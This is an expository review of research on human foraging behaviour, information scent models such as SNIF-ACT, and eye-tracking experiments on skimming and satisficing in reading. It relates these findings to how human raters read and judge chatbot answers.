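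Hutchinson and colleagues found some support for a simple short-sighted rule, in which people consider only how soon they will catch the next fish. Reaching a new pond took 25 seconds and catching the first fish there took about another 21, so a player following this rule stays until the expected wait in her present pond exceeds 46 seconds. With nearly equal ponds, the best policy brings in a fish every 34 seconds on average, so she should leave well before the expected wait reaches 46 seconds. She overlooks that the second and third fish in a new pond will also come quickly. The short-sighted rule's predictions differed from the observed average stays by 5 to 37 seconds, compared with 68 to 142 for the best policy. Hutchinson and colleagues still called the evidence only suggestive, because people in some earlier experiments, with predictable delays and more practice, had come close to maximising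 their long-run rate.

Discounting is a more general form of impatience, in which a reward loses value the longer one has to wait for it. Moving to a fresh patch always involves a wait, so a forager that discounts is reluctant to leave its current one. If discounting explains this reluctance, a forager should be as impatient in a patch task as it is when choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. Earlier attempts to predict one from the other had mostly failed, but *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports a match in rats, using a form of discounting that adds an extra penalty to anything that isn't immediate. This doesn't establish that the same holds for people. Fear of interruption, which might justify some impatience, doesn't explain how people played the fishing game. Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that, for it to do so, players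 would have had to expect an even chance of the game ending within 14 to 36 seconds.

Some players may have stayed too long because they did not want to waste the time they had already spent, which is a sunk-cost error. In the fishing game, 20% of departures came within 4 seconds of a catch, typically after a long wait, as if the player had decided to leave after one more fish. Alternatively, the catch might simply have reminded the player to think about leaving. Players also overstayed in the word game, where only 3.5% of departures followed a success so closely, so the sunk-cost error cannot be the whole explanation.

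A dislike of switching would also be consistent with overstaying. Modellers often include it as a constant that makes staying more likely regardless of the rewards, but this constant mainly measures the overstaying and does little to explain it.

If people overstay because they are still learning about the environment, they should improve with practice, and to some extent they do. In the fishing game, players were about 1.6 times as likely to leave a pond they entered after 45 minutes as one they entered after 15, other things being equal. In *BitterBuster*, a virtual-world foraging game, the average effective reward rate rose from 0.078 in the first round to 0.117 in the third. However, the overstays in the fishing table all come from the last half hour, when players had already had some time to learn.

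Harhen and Bornstein (2022), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning*, propose that staying late can be a reasonable response to uncertainty about what kinds of patch exist. Their players mined planets for gems over five blocks of six minutes. The first dig on any planet yielded about 100 gems. The second yielded about 20 on a poor planet, 50 on a middling one and 80 on a rich one, and the yield kept shrinking by the same proportion with each dig. A new planet was the same type as the last one 80% of the time, but nobody told the players this or that there were types.

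In the model, a forager sorts planets into types as it meets them and adds a new type when a planet looks unlike the earlier ones. It predicts what the next dig will yield from its experience of planets of the same type. When it is unsure of a planet's type, it places a lower value on leaving. The model predicts that such a forager will overstay, but less as it gains experience, and then more again after an unexpected change of planet type. A forager that treated all planets as one type would leave too early on average. Harhen and Bornstein report that people's behaviour was consistent with the model in which foragers infer types.

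This is the most developed of the explanations, but the experiment does not rule out the others. Harhen and Bornstein compared their model with two other learning models, one of them based on the average-rate rule, but not with models of sunk costs or diminishing satisfaction. Their model also discounts the value of leaving when someone is unsure what kind of planet she is on, but not the value of her next dig there, which is uncertain for the same reason. If it discounted both, it would predict less overstaying. They also excluded 60 of their 176 recruits, 36 of them at least partly because their stays were unusually short or long. Some of those people may have been inattentive, but others may have been the strongest cases of overstaying.

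*Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* reanalyzes two human datasets and one from rats, and attributes much of the variation in leaving times to randomness in the choices. This randomness probably would not produce overstaying by itself, because a random decision to stay adds only one more harvest, while a random decision to leave ends the visit.

### When learning is part of the gain

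In extending the theorem to foragers who also value knowledge, *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* treats that value in parallel with reward and describes a first experiment. It also suggests that curiosity and boredom may be how people sense whether there is anything left to learn. In the notation of Charnov's condition, let $k(t)$ be the value of what a reader has learned about the source after $t$ seconds, in the same units as the ordinary gain $g(t)$. She should then leave when

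$$g'(t^*) + k'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*) + k(t^*)}{T + t^*}$$

Whether a reader who values learning should stay longer depends on when the learning comes. In the invented example, switching documents takes 15 seconds, the document's total value is $G$, and the reader should leave after 38 seconds. If she also learns about the source at a steady 0.2 $G$ per minute, she should stay for 44 seconds. If all the learning comes on arrival and is worth 0.2 $G$, she should leave after 10 seconds, because she can learn as much by opening each new document. Eliassen (2009) describes the drawbacks of this kind of sampling for an animal, which spends more time travelling and may abandon a good patch too early.

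Readers can often learn a lot about a source from its first lines, such as whether the writer understood the question, so the value of learning may well be a reason for them to leave early. This is a deduction from the equation, and the fishing and apple games don't test it.

### From fish to text

People's general sensitivity to returns is the result most likely to carry over to reading. They left when finds became rare, judged the current source against what they could get elsewhere, and changed their behaviour when the environment changed. It is much less clear how to apply the numbers. Each fish was worth 20 cents and the player knew at once that she had caught it, but a reader may not recognise a valuable sentence when she reads it, and two readers may value it differently.

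People in these tasks stay too long, while readers, and raters in particular, are said to leave early. These claims seem to conflict partly because they use different standards. Overharvesting means staying past the point that maximises the rate of gain, whereas a reader who "leaves early" has usually stopped before the end. The fishing players caught a median of four fish per pond, out of an average of nearly ten. The word players found a median of 14% of the listed words in each sequence. Both groups stayed too long and still left most of what was there. A rater who stops halfway through an answer could likewise have read more than the theorem recommends.

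Raters also work under different conditions from the players. Several explanations for overstaying depend on the delay before the next reward. In most of these games, travel took 10 to 25 seconds, but a rater with two answers side by side can switch almost immediately. If delay is the main cause, raters should overstay much less than the players did. Effort seems less likely to explain the difference, since people overstayed in the word game even though it was hard work. Pay may matter more, because players earned money for each extra fish or word, whereas a rater on a fixed fee has less to gain from reading on.

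## Information scent: how headings, links and opening words guide reading

Readers usually know something about a text before they spend time on it, because links, headings and opening words suggest what it contains. Information foraging theory calls this the text's scent. A rater who stops reading an answer a third of the way through has judged the rest partly from such cues. Pirolli and his colleagues developed a way to calculate how strong a scent is.

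### The scent formula

The theory assumes that memory connects words that a person has often met together. When she reads a word, activation spreads from it to the words connected with it, which makes them easier to bring to mind. Suppose she is looking for medical treatments for cancer and sees a link containing the words "patient", "dose" and "beam". Each of them passes some activation to the words that make up her goal, and the total stands for the value she expects to find behind the link. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, write the scent of a link $L$, given a goal $G$, as

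$$IS(G, L) = \sum_{i \in G} \left( B_i + \sum_{j \in L} W_j S_{ji} \right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the words in the goal and $j$ over the words in the link. The other terms are:

- $B_i$, the activation that goal word $i$ has before she reads the link. It adds the same amount to every link while her goal stays the same, so Fu and Pirolli set it to zero.
- $S_{ji}$, the strength of association between link word $j$ and goal word $i$.
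- $W_j$, the attention that link word $j$ receives. It shrinks as links get longer, so that total attention levels off. Beyond about 20 words, a further word adds less than 1%.

The strength of association is very close to a standard measure in language statistics called pointwise mutual information:

$$S_{ji} \approx \ln \frac{P(i, j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The numerator is the chance of finding the two words near each other in ordinary text, and the denominator is what that chance would be if the words were unrelated. If a pair occurs together 20 times as often as unrelated words would, the strength is $\ln 20$, or about 3. Fu and Pirolli estimated these strengths from large collections of documents and skipped words such as "the" and "a". The strengths therefore do not depend on the behaviour of the web users Fu and Pirolli wanted to predict.

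For a small example, take a reader who wants to know whether people with kidney disease can use a certain medicine. To keep the sums short, her goal consists of the words "kidney" and "medicine". The answer in front of her has two headings, "Renal dosing" and "Further considerations". Both have two words, so attention makes no difference to the comparison and each $W_j$ can be 1. The strengths below come from invented word counts:

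| Heading word | Association with "kidney" | Association with "medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| renal | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| dosing | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| further | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| considerations | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Adding up the rows gives "Renal dosing" a scent of 13.0 and "Further considerations" a scent of 1.1. The reader is therefore likely to choose "Renal dosing", although it shares no word with her question. She will probably miss the warning about kidney disease if the writer put it under "Further considerations".

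The formula measures how closely a cue is related to the goal. It doesn't account for whether the text is true or whether the reader already knows what it contains. The heading "Renal dosing" has the same scent above a correct paragraph as above a wrong one. The association strengths also describe language in general, but a reader who has never seen the word "renal" would get little from it. Fu and Pirolli suggest calculating the strengths separately for groups with different knowledge, using texts each group is likely to have read.

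A higher scent makes a choice more likely without making it certain. In their model, the probability that a user chooses link $n$ from the links on offer is

$$P(n) = \frac{e^{IS(n)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{IS(j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how much chance enters into the choice, and Fu and Pirolli kept it at 1. With only two links, this has the same form as the reward-model equation, so a link that leads by two points again has an 88% chance. Against ten rivals that are all two points behind, its chance drops to 42%. A good heading can therefore lose readers simply because there are many other headings.

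### Choosing clusters in Scatter/Gather

Pirolli and Card first studied scent with Scatter/Gather, a browser that grouped documents into clusters and summarised each cluster in a few typical words and titles. The user picked the clusters that looked promising, and the browser pooled their documents and divided them into new clusters, usually ten. The user repeated this until a cluster was small enough to go through its titles.

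For their 1995 paper, Pirolli and Card timed four people who spent an hour collecting documents on set topics. All four were researchers at Pirolli and Card's own centre, including Pirolli and Card themselves. Their experience with the browser ranged from 2 to 96 hours. The study provided the timings needed for Pirolli and Card's models, but it did not test whether users follow scent.

In a 1997 study, Pirolli used logs of people searching 742,833 documents to test a simulated user built from 15 rules of the form "if this is on the screen, do that". At each step, the program ranked the possible actions by how well the cluster summaries matched the topic. Pirolli compared the ranking with what the person had done, then moved the program on to the person's choice so that one mismatch would not affect every later comparison. He formulated three ways of measuring the match because the method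 built into his modelling software did not suit the task. Being able to choose the measure makes a good fit somewhat less impressive. Fu and Pirolli report that the rankings in Pirolli and Card's 1999 version correlated well with the clusters people selected.

The browser summarized each cluster with its most frequent words and most typical titles, so the summaries were bound to represent unusual documents badly. A user looking for something rare could follow the scent correctly and still discard the cluster that contained it.

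### SNIF-ACT: reading links in order

SNIF-ACT (Scent-based Navigation and Information Foraging in the ACT architecture) is a simulated web user built on the same formula. ACT is a general theory of human thinking implemented as a computer program. Fu and Pirolli describe two versions of SNIF-ACT.

Version 1 evaluates every link on a page before clicking one. Fu and Pirolli compared it with detailed recordings of four people doing two tasks each. One task was to find a site selling a set of four posters for the film *Antz*. Of the 91 links they clicked, 19 had the highest scent on the page and 15 had the second highest. They clicked the link at the top of a page only twice, so they were not just choosing the first link, but they favoured links in the upper part of the page more than scent alone could explain. The average scent of the pages also fell just before people left a site, as the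 theory predicts, but with so few departures the drop could easily have been due to chance.

In version 2, the simulated user reads links one at a time from the top. After each one it can read the next link, click the best link so far or go back to the previous page. Each option has a utility, and the choice rule above turns the three utilities into probabilities. After the $n$th link, the utilities are

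$$U_{\text{read}}(n) = \frac{U_{\text{read}}(n-1) + IS_n}{1 + n}$$

$$U_{\text{click}}(n) = \frac{U_{\text{click}}(n-1) + IS_{\text{best}}}{1 + k + n}$$

$$U_{\text{back}}(n) = \overline{IS}_{\text{previous}} - \overline{IS}_{1 \ldots n} - c$$

Here $IS_n$ is the scent of the latest link and $IS_{\text{best}}$ is the highest scent so far on the page. The terms with bars are the average scent of earlier pages and the average scent of the links read on this page. Fu and Pirolli set both the constant $k$ and the cost of going back, $c$, to 5.

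Reading on is attractive at first but becomes less so as $n$ grows, because each further link takes time and is less likely to beat the best one so far. The constant $k$ makes clicking less attractive at first, so the simulated user looks at a few links before clicking one. Going back becomes attractive once the page's average scent falls far enough below that of earlier pages.

Fu and Pirolli illustrate this with a page whose links have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, followed by more links at 2, when earlier pages averaged 10. Their equations then give these probabilities:

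| Links read | Read the next link | Click the best link so far | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 3 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 57% | 8% |
| 7 | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| 9 | 23% | 37% | 40% |

Clicking overtakes reading further at the fifth link, and going back overtakes clicking at the ninth. The rule for going back resembles Charnov's condition because the simulated user compares the present page with the average elsewhere and allows for the effort of moving. However, the simulated user compares expectations formed from link texts, whereas Charnov's forager compares its actual gains.

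To test version 2, Fu and Pirolli used recordings of 74 people looking for information on one of two websites, Yahoo's help pages and the internal site of Pirolli's research centre, PARC. Each site had eight tasks, such as finding out how to stop spam or where to download an expense report. The experimenters had asked people not to use the sites' search function. That left 590 usable sessions, and Fu and Pirolli set aside the least visited 30% of pages. They then counted how often people and the model clicked each link. The fit is the share of the variation in people's clicks that each model accounts for:

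| Model | Yahoo help pages | PARC internal site |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point depends only on position | 45% | 3% |
| Version 1: all links considered | 62% | 35% |
| Version 2: links read in order | 91% | 69% |

Version 2 accounted for 80% of the variation in how many times people went back from each page on the Yahoo site, and 73% on the PARC site.

These are good fits for a model whose scent values come from general text, but the test favoured the model because Fu and Pirolli returned it to the participants' path after each mismatch. When it ran freely, it usually did worse than people on the easier tasks. For example, 94% of the participants found PARC's holiday schedule, compared with 63% of the model's runs. The logs recorded clicks but not gaze, so the idea that people read links in order is inferred from the better fit of the model that does so.

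Version 1's mistakes are the most relevant result for long texts. Across both sites, people often clicked 22 links that version 1 neglected, and 19 of these came early on their pages. Version 1 often clicked 19 links that people didn't, and 14 of these were mostly near the bottom. On four of the PARC tasks, no participant found the target page, and neither did version 2. Version 1 found it in 7% to 24% of its runs, presumably because it took account of links at the bottom of the page. A strong cue may therefore be of little use if the reader has already settled for something higher up.

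### When cues mislead

A reader has to choose what to read based on her expectations. Henley, who has studied how programmers find their way around code, describes this choice using the value $v$ and cost $c$ of each option. A forager would ideally take the option with the highest $v/c$, but because she doesn't know either number, she takes the one with the highest $E(v)/E(c)$, using her own estimates of both.

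Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, tested those estimates by comparing the value and effort that software developers predicted for their navigation choices with the actual value and effort. More than 50% of the choices produced less value than predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort. Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013), in *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, had already argued that toolmakers would learn more from a theory of how programmers navigate than from theories of the hypotheses programmers form about a bug. The error rates suggest that such tools could improve how accurately cues describe the code behind them.

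Readers would often be disappointed even by cues that are right on average, so their disappointment doesn't show that the cues were too flattering. Suppose two files are each worth 10 units, and a developer's estimate of each is equally likely to be 4 units too high or 4 too low. If she opens the one that looks better, she will be disappointed three times out of four, because she avoids disappointment only when she has underestimated both. Choosing the most promising option favours the options she has overrated, and this effect grows with the number of options.

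Underrated sections are a more serious problem than overrated ones for anyone who judges texts, because a reader who opens an overrated section finds out and can leave, while a reader who skips an underrated one normally never learns of the mistake. Figures on disappointing choices therefore can't show how much value readers missed in the sections they skipped.

The time wasted by following a wrong link depends on how the information is arranged. On a website, one wrong link can lead to several more. A user who always picks the right link reaches a page five clicks away in five steps. If she explores an average of 1.5 links from every page she visits, she makes about 20 visits, and with two links she makes 62. Fu and Pirolli describe this as a change from linear to exponential growth, which is why small improvements in link text can save so much time. Within a single document, a wrong choice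 wastes only the seconds it takes to read a useless paragraph.

### Cues inside one document

Headings, bold words, the openings of list items and the first sentences of paragraphs all give a reader clues about text she hasn't read. The closest evidence in this line of research concerns web pages divided into regions under headings. Fu and Pirolli cite a 2005 study by Blackmon, Kitajima and Polson in which people scanned the headings for the one closest in meaning to their goal. If a heading had strong scent, they concentrated on the region under it and ignored the rest of the page. People on such pages therefore seem to choose a region before looking at its contents, while Fu and Pirolli's model, SNIF-ACT, goes through the links in a single sequence. Fu and Pirolli acknowledge that the model does not account for layout and could not have predicted this behavior.

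Blackmon and her colleagues also developed a method for finding unfamiliar terms, links that compete with each other and links with weak scent on a page. Headings in a long answer can fail in the same ways. A reader may not know the term "renal dosing". The headings "Safety", "Risks" and "Precautions" in the same answer give a reader three plausible places to look for one warning. The heading "Further considerations" has almost no scent for any question.

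Unlike a heading, a first sentence is part of the text, so a reader who samples it has already begun the paragraph. It can be more informative than a heading because it may state the point outright, but it can also make the rest of the paragraph look unnecessary. For example, a reader who sees only "This medicine is generally safe" has no hint of an exception at the end of the paragraph. Experiments on skimming have measured how much time readers spend on paragraph openings. Bold type presumably works by drawing more attention to certain words, which would mean a larger $W_j$ in the scent formula, but SNIF-ACT had no such feature.

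Cues need to be quick to take in as well as informative. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour, 2024) mentions earlier research that found no sign of scent-following among people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. Someone who hears a text in sequence can't glance at five headings in a second, so headings are much less useful to them.

Suppose an 800-word answer has five sections of equal length, each taking 40 seconds to read, and the fact a reader needs is in one of them. Without headings, and with no idea where to start, she reads three sections on average before she has found it, which takes 120 seconds. If the headings always lead her to the right section, she needs 40 seconds. If she picks a wrong section first, she needs 140 on average. With headings that lead her to the right section four times out of five, she needs 60 seconds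 on average, half as long as without headings.

These figures assume that she keeps looking until she finds the fact. If she reads only the section that looks most relevant, she will miss the fact one time in five with the same headings, and may conclude that the answer doesn't contain it. That mistake matters much more than the lost 20 seconds. A rater who has to notice an error has even less to guide her, because she doesn't know there is an error to look for. No heading mentions it, and the user's question gives her no reason to prefer the paragraph that contains it.

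The formula is generally difficult to apply to raters because their goal, to decide which answer is better, contains few words that a heading could match. Fu and Pirolli gave their participants specific things to find, and they note that many people search with only a vague goal. A rater may substitute the words of the user's question, in which case scent would lead her to the parts that are most obviously on topic. She would then be better able to judge whether an answer addresses the question than to judge its caveats and side remarks.

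### What changes when a chatbot writes the answer

On the web, a reader sees many cues outside a text before opening it. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour imagine a graduate who wants to learn about mutual funds. With a search engine, she can compare the results' titles, snippets and the reputations of the sites, whereas a chatbot gives her one answer. Their paper is a thought experiment informed by earlier studies and their own unfinished laboratory study, and they present its claims as hypotheses that still need testing.

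One hypothesis is that users treat a whole conversation as a single patch that grows with each exchange, because nothing clearly marks where one topic ends and the next begins. Another is that chatbot users can't see the alternatives. A searcher can see other results she might read instead, and a rater can at least see a second answer, but a chatbot user doesn't know what other answers were possible, so she has no sense of what she gives up by staying with this one. If so, she lacks the average rate needed for the comparison in Charnov's theorem.

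Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour also propose that chatbot users rely partly on trust where they would otherwise rely on scent. A user can't inspect an answer before she asks her question, so she bases her expectations on her past experience with the chatbot and what she has heard about it. Once the answer arrives, she reads the first few lines, or looks at its structure and length, to estimate whether it is relevant and how hard it will be to follow. She may also look for signs of accuracy, such as citations. How much effort she puts into checking depends on how serious a mistake would be for her and how much she trusts the system. On this account, a user who trusts a chatbot too much has misjudged value and cost.

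The proposal is plausible for the moment before the user asks her question, but it explains less about how she reads the answer. Trust in a chatbot raises or lowers her expectations of every paragraph alike, so it could affect how much she reads or checks. Explaining why she reads one paragraph and skips another still requires the cues in the text.

In a generated answer, the model writes the headings, links and opening words itself. Human authors also write their own headings, but a web reader can check them against the site's reputation or what other pages say. A chatbot user can at least ask for a different arrangement, but a rater has to work with the headings she is given. Azzopardi and Roegiest count the user's ability to prescribe format and structure among the advantages of generated text.

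Her choice may also influence the headings that future models write. If many raters prefer an answer because its headings make it look thorough, without reading the sections under them, training could reward such headings whether or not the sections are any good. None of these studies of scent tests this possibility. It depends on what raters look at, which other researchers have begun to record with eye tracking.

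## Experiments on stopping and skipping within texts

Someone with more relevant text than time must decide how much of each text to read. Reader and Payne, who published two experiments on this choice in 2007, distinguish two strategies. In "sampling", a person glances at all the texts and then chooses among them. In "satisficing", she reads one text until her rate of gain seems to drop below a threshold, then moves to the next.

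Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in 1956 to describe how people accept an option that meets their standard, such as an offer on a house. A reader who satisfices repeatedly decides whether the text in front of her meets her standard. This strategy is easy to use because she never has to compare two texts, but she may run out of time before she opens the best one.

### Choosing among texts on the heart

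Reader and Payne gave people 7 or 15 minutes to learn about the human heart from four online texts of about 1,500 words each, then had them write a short essay. The easiest text came from a children's book and the hardest from a medical textbook. An average reader would need about 25 minutes to read all four.

Far more participants satisficed than sampled. Those who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts, although they could judge difficulty only from the texts themselves. In the second experiment, Reader and Payne added a short overview of each text, and sampling became the most common strategy, presumably because the overviews made the texts easier to judge in advance. The change of strategy did not affect how much people learned. If two model answers each open with a summary, a rater might likewise compare the summaries before reading further, though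 Reader and Payne's participants were trying to learn from the texts, not rank them.

In *Adaptive browsing*, Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) used the same texts to test whether people favour easier reading when time is short. Some participants had 15 minutes. Others had to read for at least 30 minutes and could continue to 45, but most stopped soon after 30. Half of the participants had four texts and half had eight. The menu showed only authors' names and page numbers, and the order of the texts varied from person to person. Everyone took a test on the heart beforehand and then studied for a similar one.

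Wilkinson and colleagues counted someone as a sampler if she opened all the texts, or any four of the eight, in the first third of her time. They counted her as a satisficer if her longest visit to each text was her first. Of the 60 people in the analysis, 76.7% satisficed, 6.7% sampled and 16.7% did neither. They divided their time as follows:

| Texts available | Text | Share of time with 15 minutes | Share of time with 30 to 45 minutes |
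|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Easiest | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| Four | Hardest | 11.3% | 17.1% |
| Eight | Each of the two easiest, on average | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| Eight | Each of the two hardest, on average | 10.1% | 16.0% |

When readers had less time, they spent a larger share of it on the easy texts. Wilkinson and colleagues found the same shift when they looked only at the satisficers' first visits. With four texts, the satisficers spent 40.4% of their time on the easiest one under more time pressure and 23.0% under less. Apparently readers can adjust how they divide their time without comparing the texts first.

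A threshold on the rate of gain would produce this shift. Suppose that a reader has a fixed total time $H$ to divide among several texts, that text $i$ has the gain function $g_i$, and that switching takes no time. She gains the most by choosing the times $t_i$ so that

$$g_i'(t_i) = \theta \ \text{ for every text she reads,} \qquad \sum_i t_i = H$$

If the marginal rates differed, the reader could gain more by moving a minute from the text with the lower rate to the one with the higher rate. The common rate $\theta$ is her threshold, which should be higher when she has less time. This is Charnov's condition with a fixed amount of time instead of an endless supply of texts.

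For example, take an easy text that offers 10 units of value and delivers 63% of them in the first 5 minutes, and a hard one that offers 30 units but needs 20 minutes to deliver the same share. The easy text starts at 2 units per minute and the hard one at 1.5, but the easy one runs out sooner. The best division is then:

| Total time | Threshold | Share of time on the easy text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.30 units per minute | 43% |
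| 15 minutes | 0.87 units per minute | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 0.48 units per minute | 24% |

The percentages depend on the invented curves, but they move in the same direction as the readers' choices did.

One earlier result conflicts with this. In Reader and Payne's first experiment, people with 15 minutes favoured the easiest text more than people with 7 minutes did. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that 7 minutes was too short for a preference to develop, and point out that prior knowledge also had less effect in that group. This is plausible, since an average reader covers little more than one of the four texts in 7 minutes. But they proposed the explanation after the results were known and did not test it.

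It is also unclear how much the readers gained by dividing their time as they did. In the 2012 experiment, people with at least twice as long to study scored no higher on the test or on a second essay. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the test may not have measured everything people could have learned. They claim that readers adapt in a sensible direction, but do not claim that readers divide their time optimally.

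In their second experiment, Wilkinson and colleagues told 24 people to expect either easy or difficult questions. Those expecting easy questions spent 43.1% of their time on the easiest of four texts and 9.5% on the hardest, compared with 21.3% and 19.3% for those expecting difficult questions. With so few people, the difference for the hardest text could be due to chance. Sampling was more common than in the first experiment. Three of the 12 people expecting easy questions sampled, as did six of the 12 expecting difficult ones, but this difference could also be due to chance. Wilkinson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a difficult goal makes people more anxious to find the right text quickly.

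In these experiments, a reader counts as a satisficer if she never returns to a text, whatever made her leave it. Someone who reads the texts in menu order until time runs out would therefore count as one, even if she never monitored her rate of gain.

But reading the texts in menu order would not produce a preference for easy ones, because the order varied. On average, people reading this way would have spent about as long on the hardest text as on the easiest, or longer if they read it more slowly. With four texts and 15 minutes, participants spent more than three times as long on the easiest as on the hardest, so many must have left the hard texts early or avoided them. They may have left because their rate of gain had fallen, or because the opening paragraph showed that the text was beyond them. Wilkinson and colleagues' measurements do not distinguish between these reasons, and only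 the first involves a text yielding less as someone reads it.

### Skimming one long document

In *Text Skimming* (2009), Duggan and Payne studied how people read a single document that is too long for the time available. Previous research had found little sign that skimming is selective. In Masson's 1982 experiments, for example, faster reading reduced memory for important and unimportant material about equally. Duggan and Payne thought that the texts in this research, mostly between 100 and 1,000 words, were too short to give readers much to skip. They also thought that drops in memory for important and unimportant material were hard to compare when the two started from different levels. They therefore held reading time constant and varied how freely readers could choose what to read.

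One set of experiments used two adapted magazine articles, one on hypnosis (3,134 words) and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (3,252 words), each divided into 11 pages with headings. Readers had a little over five minutes per article. Finishing in that time would have required reading 600 words per minute, and someone reading at the normal speed of about 225 would have covered just over a third of the article. In the first experiment, each of the 32 students skimmed one article and read the other at normal speed with only its first or second half available.

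Afterwards the students judged 54 statements about the whole article as true or false. Some were about ideas that other students had rated as important, some about unimportant details, and some about conclusions that a reader could infer. Duggan and Payne scored the answers using a standard measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ and $F$ are the shares of true and false statements that a reader accepts as true, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A reader who guesses scores 0, while one who accepts 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones scores about 1.7.

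Skimming helped with important statements, for which the average score was 1.67 after skimming and 1.13 after reading half the article. It made no reliable difference for unimportant statements (0.92 and 0.86) or inferences (1.38 and 1.21). Duggan and Payne then ran three more experiments with different comparison groups, each with 32 new students. The scores for important statements across all four were:

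| Experiment | What the comparison group could read | Skimming | Comparison group | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 | Yes |
| 2 | First half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 | No |
| 2 | Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.21 | No |
| 3A | Half of a website with few links | 1.19 | 1.22 | No |
| 3B | Half of a website with more links | 1.44 | 1.05 | Yes |

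In experiment 1, skimming also made people more likely to call a statement true, whether or not it was. For unimportant details, they accepted 70% of true statements and 40% of false ones after skimming, compared with 61% and 32% after reading half the article. Duggan and Payne found this tendency again in experiment 3A but not in the other two experiments. Skimming may therefore make a reader feel that a claim fits the text when it contradicts a sentence she skipped.

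Duggan and Payne conclude that skimmers benefited mainly from spreading their reading across the text. The test in experiment 1 covered the whole article, so students who had seen only half of it knew little about the other half. Skimmers could therefore have done better without picking out the important parts. Experiment 2 gives a better comparison because both groups could cover the whole article, and skimming had no detectable advantage.

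Duggan and Payne had expected readers of the first halves of paragraphs to do better than readers of the second halves, because writers tend to put important material first. The scores did not differ reliably. But they had adjusted where they divided the paragraphs to give each half the same number of important test statements, so any tendency of writers to favour openings would have had little effect on the scores.

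### Where skimmers looked

Experiment 2 produced usable eye-tracking recordings of 28 skimmers. They spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, on paragraphs higher on the page, and on earlier pages. Most read the article in order and seldom went back. In experiment 1, skimmers opened an average of 9.2 of the 11 pages, and 31 of the 32 students visited the pages in order, not counting returns to earlier pages.

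Duggan and Payne explain this behaviour as satisficing, with each paragraph as a patch. A skimmer starts every paragraph, but because she has little time, she sets a high threshold that most paragraphs soon fail to meet. She then jumps to the start of the next. This would explain why she pays more attention to the beginnings of paragraphs than to the ends, even if she knows nothing about the ends.

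Eye-movement recordings suggest that readers know something about a page before they start reading it. Duggan and Payne measured how long readers looked at a half-paragraph when their gaze first entered it. The average was 3.7 milliseconds per word for first halves and 1.3 for second halves. A half-paragraph contained about 53 words, so readers looked at a first half for only about a fifth of a second and a second half for less than a tenth. Duggan and Payne attribute these short times to a habit of glancing over a whole page before settling down to read. This is a kind of sampling, on a smaller scale than opening several documents. The glance is too brief for readers to evaluate an argument, but they could notice a number, a name or the length of a paragraph.

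Duggan and Payne (2011) reanalysed the same recordings in *Skim reading by satisficing*. They report that readers directed their attention to the most important information and that this improved their test scores. This is a stronger claim about selection than they made in 2009. A preference for the beginnings of paragraphs cannot easily explain the result, given how they had balanced the test statements.

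But readers who look longer at important sentences may not know in advance which sentences to skip. They may recognise that a sentence matters only after starting it, and then slow down. Masson had similarly suggested that skimmers cannot pick out the important passages but think harder about the relevant ones they come across. If so, readers give extra attention only to the important sentences they reach, and miss any at the end of a paragraph they abandon. The 2011 analysis uses the same readers as the 2009 findings, so it is not independent support for them.

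In Experiments 3A and 3B, Duggan and Payne turned the articles into small websites. Readers in 3A had to return to the home page to change topics, while those in 3B could go directly to the next topic. Skimming beat reading half the site only in 3B, so they concluded that skimming works better when navigation is easy. One would expect this from the theorem, because harder navigation adds to the time or effort of switching. In one of their earlier experiments, people who had to click to see a page of instructions also read more of it on each visit.

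The evidence on website layout is weak. Duggan and Payne did not randomly assign readers to the two sites within one experiment. They attribute the lack of an advantage for skimmers in 3A to poorer skimming, and the skimmers' average score was 0.25 lower there than in 3B. But the comparison group's average was also 0.17 higher in 3A, which accounts for much of the change in the skimmers' advantage.

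### Testing the threshold

Satisficing predicts that readers spend less time on later material as its value declines. Readers did spend less time on later pages, but so did the comparison groups, whom Duggan and Payne had told to read straight through at normal speed. In experiment 1, students restricted to half of an article spent less time per word on its last page than on its first. The time limit could explain this without students leaving a patch because its yield had dropped. Some of them probably ran out of time before finishing, which by itself would lower the average for the last page, and they may also have hurried as the on-screen clock counted down.

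The decline also differed between articles. In experiment 2, readers who saw the first half of every paragraph spent 278 milliseconds per word at the beginning of the hypnosis article and 103 at the end. For the article on attention-deficit disorder, there was no decline, with 178 milliseconds per word at the beginning and 189 at the end. The articles' content could explain this difference, but so could differences between the groups of students who read them.

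In another eye-tracking study, *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) asked people to read single pages normally, thoroughly, to check the spelling, or by skimming. In normal reading, people also sped up, spending less time per character as they moved down the page. In skimming, time per character fell only about a quarter as steeply, and people were no less likely to look at words lower down. Judged by this decline alone, normal readers would seem to satisfice more than skimmers. However, the skimmers read single pages with no time limit, so they may have had no reason to leave anything out.

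The skimmers' longer looks at the first halves of paragraphs are better evidence for satisficing, but they also need to be compared with ordinary reading. Duggan and Payne analysed gaze only for the skimmers, and their comparison group could see only one half of each paragraph. *Eye Movements in Information-Seeking Reading* (Shubi and Berzak, 2023) offers a rough comparison, since its paragraphs averaged 109 words, almost the same as Duggan and Payne's. Its 269 readers answered a question about each paragraph, and those who saw the question only after reading spent less and less time per word as the paragraph went on. Some of the difference between the halves would therefore probably have appeared even if the skimmers had not used a threshold.

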